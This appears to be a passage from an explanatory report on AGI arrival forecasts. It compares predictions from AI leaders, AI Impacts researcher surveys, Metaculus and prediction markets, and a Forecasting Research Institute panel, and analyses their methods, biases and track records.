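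In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. He says this came true at Anthropic and some other firms, but that people wrongly took it to mean companies would need 90% fewer programmers.

### Whether AGI is always 20 years away

Winston joked that human-level intelligence is forever 20 years off, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found a similar pattern in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time it was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that forecasters seldom have to answer for it.

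But only about a third of the predictions fell in that range. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes the evidence that experts are no better than other people at predicting AGI, but it doesn't show that they are better.

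The collection is a poor sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts and found that five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. He puts the remainder at 29, but his total implies 19. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the same futurists, and he thinks searchers from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. Patterns in these dates may therefore reflect social ties among the forecasters and collectors.

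In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% said computers would show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. The largest group was right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022. Most of the experts surveyed did not expect success within 20 years, even though the survey took place near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype, from 1956 to 1973. He found no other survey of this kind until 2005.

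For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs and asked them by what year there would be at least a 50% chance that AGI existed. The 18 who answered gave an average of 2099, which was 81 years away. Their answers varied widely, with Kurzweil giving the earliest year and Brooks the latest. Two of the 18 chose 2036 or earlier, and four chose 2040 or earlier. A few very late answers can raise an average, but the median was also in the 2090s. The group was small, but its answers show how distant AGI seemed to many experts before large language models.

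The old joke doesn't fit the newest forecasts either. Kurzweil's wait has shrunk from 30 years to three because he kept his date, and Hassabis and Amodei predict waits well below 15 years. Shorter forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, but they are easier to check. If AGI has not appeared by 2030, Hassabis's October forecast will have failed.

### What pulls dates earlier or later

Several of the people who predict early dates run companies that need investors to believe them. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that Anthropic planned to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion when it went public, by selling about 801 million of its own shares at $70 to $78 each. In a video for those investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be relics of the past in less than a decade. His forecast is about medicine, but it depends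 on very capable AI arriving soon.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei warned that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits of their technology. An Agence France-Presse profile in The Standard, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports that some people see him as a humanist worried about society, and others as an operator who exploits fear of AI to help his company.

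Money can't be the whole explanation. Kurzweil settled on 2029 long before he joined Google. In 2007, when Amodei was a doctoral student, he told a friend that the singularity would come by 2040, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. That was long before he had shares to sell, although he now gives an earlier date.

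Anthropic's caution in buying computing power could reflect doubt about AGI or only doubt about sales, and an outsider can't tell which. Patel asked Amodei, its chief executive, why the company didn't buy as much as it could if a country of geniuses was only a year or two away. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He said that if he bought computing power on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and was wrong by one year, the company would go bankrupt.

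Some forecasts also have a political purpose. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he used urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. This gives him a reason to stress the early end of his range, though his date may still be sincere.

Selection affects even forecasters with nothing to sell, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to spend a career on it. The people who know most about AGI research therefore also tend to be those who expected it soon. When AI Impacts divided the old collection by occupation, researchers who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and some sixty years among the least optimistic. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, nearly half of the 60 people surveyed at a 2011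 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030.

Journalists choose which of an expert's dates to report. Futurism's treatment of Winston's 20-year estimate was mild compared with a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser points out that the article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". People still cite the quotation as proof that early researchers were foolish. In a milder case, a Tom's Guide headline gives Hassabis's date as 2028, although the article says 2028 or 2029.

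Professional caution, however, discourages bold forecasts. After the disappointments of the early 1970s, researchers had learned that such forecasts could damage the field's credibility and reduce its funding. The collection Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, reportedly aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 he was telling journalists that it would take "five to 500 years".

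Winston felt the same pressure. "We're being whipsawed by our history," he told *Fortune* in 1982, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that when money was short, researchers had become locked into exaggerating more and more, and he feared a new fad would end in another disappointment. His reluctance to give Futurism a date 35 years later fits that experience. Many of Ford's interviewees were just as wary in 2018. Of the 18 who gave him a year, only Kurzweil and Brooks let him print their names with their forecasts.

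## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey puts the same question to everyone in a defined group of researchers, which removes some of the selection that occurs when famous experts decide when to offer a date and journalists decide which dates to print. The newest large survey gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, ran it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Earlier surveys gave dates from 2040 to 2061, and much of that range comes from differences in who answered and how the question was worded.

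### From 2012 to 2023

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of their 2014 paper, gives the wording and the answers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which HLMI would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". HLMI had its weaker meaning here, covering most professions rather than every task.

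| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 10% date | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 |

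Unlike the 2040 attributed to Winston, this 2040 was the median of an expert survey. But it depends heavily on the people at the AGI conferences, who had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or 2050. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), suspected that people who research AGI tend to predict early dates.

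The average 50% date was 2081, or 41 years after the median, because a few people chose years centuries away.

Walsh also describes a poll by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI, so the Fellows weren't necessarily contradicting Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The "more than 25 years" category is also very broad, covering both 2045 and 2400.

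AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016, using the stricter definition of HLMI. It also writes to a different group, people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they are interested in AGI.

| Survey | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
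| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 saw a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years, or by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The second date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, more likely because the survey asked a different population about a harder milestone than because researchers became less optimistic during deep learning's first great successes.

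A separate survey in 2019 had almost the same result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports the answers of 296 researchers who had presented at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016. They gave a 50% chance that machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. The median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was also 2060 (2059 in some accounts), so it had hardly moved in six years.

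Researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Articles that give 2040 for this survey repeat an error that Dilmegani has since corrected. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a median of 2040, but it was done ten years earlier and used a weaker milestone.

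### The survey of December 2024

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues (five conferences and a journal). It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The primary report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey a year earlier had 1,198 more respondents.

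The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042. The equivalent year for full automation of labour moved from 2116 to 2098.

Portfolio reports that researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If their forecast date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen to 37 years. The other 19 years of the drop came from researchers moving their forecast to an earlier date.

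### How three answers become one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives three points of a forecast, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts finds the gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve, that passes closest to these points and uses it to estimate that person's probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

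An average of this kind can differ from what a typical respondent thinks. If three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 20% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, the average is 40%, though two of the three consider it unlikely. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the individual dates, which is another reason not to compare their 2040 with the later figures.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that analysts have to use judgement in choosing both a family of curves and a way of combining them. The choice of curve matters most for the parts of the forecast that respondents said least about. For example, a respondent who gives a 5% chance in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 20% in 40 hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that year comes from the fitted curve.

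The combined curve for 2023 is very close to the constant-rate model used above for Winston's breakthrough. With a median wait of 24 years, the model gives 11% by 2027, compared with 10% in the survey. With a median wait of 93 years, it reproduces the 2023 respondents' 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The model therefore seems reasonable for the years in between, and for the 2024 survey, with median waits of 18 and 74 years. The results are estimates, and AI Impacts did not publish them.

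| Survey and milestone | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 31% | 39% |
| HLMI, 2024 | 37% | 46% |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 | 9% | 12% |
| Full automation of labour, 2024 | 11% | 14% |

These forecasts count from the time of each survey, so they include the chance that the milestone would arrive before now. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and nothing else has changed, the 2024 answers imply about a 32% chance that it will arrive by 2036 and a 42% chance by 2040. The corresponding figures for full automation are 9% and 12%.

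### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts asks each respondent for the three points in one of two ways, chosen at random. Under the "fixed probabilities" wording, respondents say how many years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the "fixed years" wording, they say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same curve under both wordings.

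Researchers consistently give later forecasts when asked how likely artificial general intelligence is by a fixed year than when asked in which year its probability will reach a fixed level. One possible reason is that a person asked when the chance will reach 50% has to name a year and tends to pick one fairly soon, while a person asked about the next 20 years can give a low probability. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers, which is sensible if the truth lies about midway between them, but nobody knows whether it does. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so their wording also favoured an early date.

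Asking about full automation of labour instead of HLMI has a far larger effect. The 50% dates for the two milestones were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Because the gap appears in four consecutive surveys, it isn't due to sampling error.

On a literal reading, the respondents expect machines to beat people at every task two or three human generations before every occupation can be automated. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked what they imagine happening in those decades, when machines would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. He suspects they chose not to think about it very hard. Grace and colleagues say they can't explain the gap either, and Portfolio reports that it is still unexplained in the 2024 results.

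The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for machines that can do "every task". Before giving a date for full automation, they considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which brings the hardest cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and may make an AI researcher think of the sort of task found in a benchmark.

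The fitted curves may also contribute to the gap between the two milestones. The fixed-years questions stop at 50 years or less, so for the people who answered them, the analyst has to extrapolate to reach a date as late as 2116. The 10% dates depend less on extrapolation, and in the 2023 survey they are 10 years apart (2027 and 2037) rather than 69. Ten years is still a large difference over so short a period.

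Reports of the surveys nearly always lead with HLMI, but there is no obvious reason to think that researchers answer more carefully about tasks than about occupations. Averaging the 2024 survey's probabilities for the two wordings, again assuming no arrival before 2027, gives about 20% by 2036 and 27% by 2040. The choice of wording changes the ten-year forecast by more than opinion shifted between 2023 and 2024.

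Changes in the forecasts over time are easier to trust than the forecast dates themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, so any bias from their wording should be about the same each time. Since 2022, the forecast dates for both milestones have moved closer.

### Other polls of experts

Elon University in North Carolina canvassed technology experts in 2023 about life in 2040, including whether AGI could be in wide use by then. A canvassing collects written opinions from whoever chooses to send them, so it isn't a sample of any population, and it produces no median date. The organisers picked the year 2040, so the experts who discussed AGI in 2040 weren't predicting that it would arrive then. The question closely resembles the "pervasive by 2040" claim attributed to Winston, but nothing shows that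 the claim came from the canvassing.

In the AAAI panel's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, but the survey gave no date for its arrival. Their doubt is evidence that AGI is far off only if the other ideas needed will take a long time to find.

A newer poll suggests that many researchers expect to find them quickly. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on a Romanian technology site, gives these answers:

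- 22.3% said that AGI already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought it impossible.

Two-thirds therefore thought AGI was already here or would come within about five years. But 52.4% of the same people said that reaching it requires a fundamental discovery, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. At least 19 of the 103 respondents must think both that a fundamental discovery is needed and that AGI exists or is at most five years off. Any of them who think AGI already exists have contradicted themselves, while those who expect it soon share the outlook of Khoja and Hiscott, who count on a breakthrough within a few years.

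The poll is small, and Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews chose the people it questioned. The poll's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work and cost, so it is much easier to meet than HLMI. The poll is weak evidence that researchers as a whole now expect AGI by 2031, but somewhat better evidence that the HLMI dates don't reflect what they expect of AI in desk work.

### Who answers

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the result could be far off. For example, if the respondents' average chance of HLMI by 2036 were 37% and the others would have said 27%, the average for everyone invited would be 28%.

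In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter worked out that paying the participants had cost about $138,000. The commenter proposed inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering each of them more, perhaps $100. This is good statistical advice. With several hundred replies, the random sampling error is already only a percentage point or two, so further replies add little, while a higher response rate would reduce nonresponse bias, whose size is unknown. Paul Christiano replied by asking how large that bias was likely to be, which is important but hard to estimate.

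Korzekwa and colleagues checked for response bias. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, they report that most groups they compared responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the answers. The comparison can't show whether, within a group, researchers with strong feelings about AGI were more likely to reply.

People can also decline to take a survey because they dislike its premises. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, criticised the framing of the 2023 survey's questions about human extinction in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Those questions were in the same questionnaire as the ones about timing.

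According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents staff at the companies building the most advanced AI systems. AI Impacts finds its invitees through published papers, and those companies now publish less. Their staff have seen unreleased systems and often expect AGI sooner, so including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

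### How well researchers forecast

Grace and colleagues caution that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting them. The drop from 2060 to 2047 supports this. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the little more than a year between the two surveys. Changing a forecast after a surprise is reasonable, but a 13-year change means either that the 2022 respondents had badly misjudged what was coming or that the 2023 respondents overreacted to it.

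The answers about smaller milestones suggest a third possibility, that respondents never held their long-range dates firmly. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved by only about one year on average. If respondents had thought of HLMI as the last in a line of such tasks, its date should have moved by a similar amount, unless they had reason to think the later tasks had become much easier. It seems more likely that they had a general impression of how fast AI was progressing, and that ChatGPT changed it.

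AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, so part of the 13-year change in the forecast could reflect different respondents. The change from 2047 to 2042 doesn't have this problem because the six venues stayed the same.

In 2016, respondents gave at least even odds that AI would reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. They expected that by 2026 it would be able to write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, and ChatGPT could do so by early 2023. In 2022, researchers expected AI to need until about 2027 to write simple Python programs, which 80,000 Hours thinks it managed in 2023 or 2024. Physical tasks have taken longer than expected. The 2016 respondents thought a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none did.

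Half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so some early arrivals don't count against a forecaster. But the early ones are concentrated in language and code, where progress since 2022 has been fastest. This is a reason to expect researchers' dates to be too late for a milestone that excludes physical work. It is a weaker reason to expect the same for HLMI, which also requires machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

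The 2024 answers were also old by the time they appeared, 21 months after the fieldwork. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results should be out soon. That October, she was still promising them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The respondents had therefore not seen an AI system win gold at the mathematical Olympiad, or any of the systems of 2026. It is unclear whether they would now give a date well before 2042. The Cybernews poll suggests they would, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answered in the spring of 2026, had a median of 2050 even on the assumption that AGI comes this century.

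## Forecasting platforms and panels of forecasters

Researchers usually answer a survey once, and nobody scores their answers. Forecasting platforms and standing panels let people revise their forecasts and later compare them with what happened. The AGI dates from these sources still differ widely. In October 2026, the median on Metaculus was November 2030, about 20 years earlier than the date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

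### The two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the platform's scoring system gives users a reason to keep their forecasts up to date. On a question about a date, each user gives a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus averages users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to newer ones. A forecast's weight is proportional to e^√*n*, where *n* is its place in the order from oldest to newest.

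With 1,900 users, this formula gives half the total weight to the 60 or so who revised their forecasts most recently. The median can therefore move by years while most users leave their forecasts unchanged. Scores also matter less than usual for the two AGI questions, because nobody gets a final score until a question resolves, and these can stay open until about 2200.

The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the same tests for "AGI" itself, and "weakly" was added later. The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its rules.

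| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Average 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects |
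| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

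In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Both questions require a single system to do all the tasks. The weaker question also requires that the system can explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game, so that a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together.

The weaker question can resolve through a demonstration or through a confident, credible statement by the developer. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The resolution date is the day the system's abilities became public, even if the vote comes much later.

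### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

In early 2020 the median for weakly general AI was around 2050. It later fell sharply, and two of the dates it reached, October 2025 and January 2026, have passed. The table covers both questions since the start of 2025, and its February 2026 values come from Dilmegani.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | not available | April 2030 |
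| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | not available |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | not available | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, although AI systems were improving quickly. One possible reason is that nobody runs the tests the question requires. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, and companies have little to gain from showing that their models can learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. On Manifold, where people bet play money, one trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no because of that game and the requirement for a single system.

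From October 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast slipped by almost exactly a month per month, staying 24 months away each time. This is what should happen if only a demonstration is missing and none arrives. But the constant-rate model of Winston's breakthrough also predicts a constant wait, so the pattern doesn't prove that the technology was ready.

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 23 September 2026, the forecast's lower quartile, which was already more than a month in the past. Some users may have forgotten to update their forecasts. Others may think that a qualifying system already exists and that the judges will eventually backdate its arrival.

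The age of the tests explains less. Language models reached the SAT score years ago, so that requirement can't be delaying the date. The limit on training data might be, because developers now train models on huge collections of web pages, and few could show that theirs contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Models have also come close to passing the conversation test but have not passed it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five minutes, but under the harder question, hostile judges get two hours.

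Forecasters also came to doubt in 2025 that AGI would arrive as soon as they had expected. The median for general AI moved more than three years later between February and October, far too much for a missing demonstration to explain. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters who use roughly the same definition of AGI, which doesn't involve video games or model cars. Several of them, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, also moved their dates later during 2025.

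Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their forecast moved it earlier, but the weaker question's median kept moving later. Doubt about the technology therefore explains much of the movement in 2025, and the missing demonstrations probably explain more of the movement in 2026.

By October, both medians had moved sharply earlier. The median for general AI was 27 months earlier than in the June Metaculus forecast. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra between the two forecasts, but the figures don't show why people changed their minds, and a few dozen active users could have caused much of the shift.

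The October forecast for general AI has an upper quartile of October 2036, which means about a 75% chance of arrival within ten years. A lognormal curve through the median and upper quartile puts the chance by the end of 2040 at about 82%. The same method applied to the June forecast gives about 65% within ten years and 74% by the end of 2040.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute selects its forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from AI research, industry, policy and economics. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them.

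From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey that produced the 2050 median. To pass its test, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 at nearly all desk work, which is much harder than meeting the criteria of either Metaculus question. A footnote to the published results gives another definition, in which AI beats "top human performance", so a quick reader could think the test is even harder than it is.

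Letting a majority of the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids Metaculus's problem of tests that go out of date. But the panel's members are then forecasting one another's opinions, and they may take years to agree that a system already meets the definition.

The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their conditional median was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come after 2065 if it arrives this century.

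Multiplying medians in this way can give a misleading result. Suppose three people give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives an 86%, 24% and 15% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 24%.

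With that caution, fitting a lognormal curve to the experts' 25% date of 2039 and their 2050 median gives an unconditional chance of roughly 15% by the end of 2036 and 23% by the end of 2040. The institute didn't publish these figures.

The experts' other answers suggest that they think AI could transform society without reaching AGI. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, well above the 23% for AGI. Part of the difference may be because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. But a system that fails the AGI test in a few occupations could still change the others.

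The panel's 15% for the next ten years is far below the 75% on Metaculus. Only a little of the gap is due to timing, since Metaculus users already gave about 65% in June, a few weeks after the panel answered. The definitions probably matter more, because the short tests in the Metaculus question are much easier to pass than the panel's comparison with skilled professionals in every desk occupation, even though the Metaculus question includes a robot and the panel's definition doesn't. The forecasters differ too, and nobody has asked both groups about both definitions, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

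### A Samotsvety forecast with a new date

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions. Dilmegani reports that eight of its members updated their AGI forecast in January 2026, giving a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164.

The forecast is probably three years older. Samotsvety published an update by eight forecasters in January 2023, and the figures appear to be the same. That date also fits better, because a 10% chance by 2026 was then a forecast for the next few years, and the earlier forecast that Dilmegani compares it with comes from 2022. If the forecast does date from January 2023, the team made it before GPT-4 came out, and it isn't evidence of what these forecasters think now.

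A lognormal curve starting in 2023 and fitted to the team's 10% and 50% dates gives about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 48% by the end of 2040. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, those chances fall to about 33% and 42%. The team's 2041 is close to the 2040 credited to Winston, but it is a median, and the team also gave a 10% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive until after 2164.

### What a market price can mean

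On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar is usually taken to mean that traders see a 40% chance of the event. Dilmegani gives two such prices from January 2026: 40% on Kalshi that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and 9% on Polymarket that it would do so by 2027. Both leave out the possibility that another company achieves AGI first.

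Reading a contract's price as a probability works less well over long periods, because a trader's money is tied up until the contract pays. Suppose a trader believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract bought at 50 cents has an expected payout of 60 cents, a gain of only 1.8% a year. The trader should buy only below about 41 cents and bet against AGI only above about 73 cents. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to do either. For a contract that pays in one year, that range narrows to about 58 to 62 cents.

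An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on stakes, but it can't fix a problem specific to AGI, which may have changed the world by the time the winnings are paid. Someone who expects AGI to bring great abundance or a catastrophe has little use for a dollar paid only if AGI arrives.

Manifold's play money weakens the incentive further, and its headline dates can be misleading. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question. One snapshot shows 23 traders and an "expected" year of 2036, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. The two forecasts may hardly differ, because an expected year is an average, and a few very late dates pull it up. A lognormal curve that fits the October forecast on Metaculus has an average of about 2037 if all dates after 2100, when the Manifold market closes, count as 2100.

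Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* describes a larger market on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test. In January 2026 its forecast was 2035, according to Dilmegani. A month later, 178 Metaculus users gave a median of April 2029 for a similar test. Averaging may also explain some of that difference.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Metaculus has done modestly better than chance on AI questions that have resolved. Its community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

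The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked. But the institute had previously found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

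The survey that produced the 2050 date had a similar problem. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures these task lengths, published a result of 3.1 hours.

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics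 by 2040. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the solution.

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the fast and slow trends. Anyone who did the same would have been wrong on many questions for the same reason. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which also matters for AGI.

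Accuracy over one year may be a poor guide to accuracy over the next ten. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Next year's benchmark scores can't settle a disagreement between two forecasters who expect the same scores but disagree about what they imply for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

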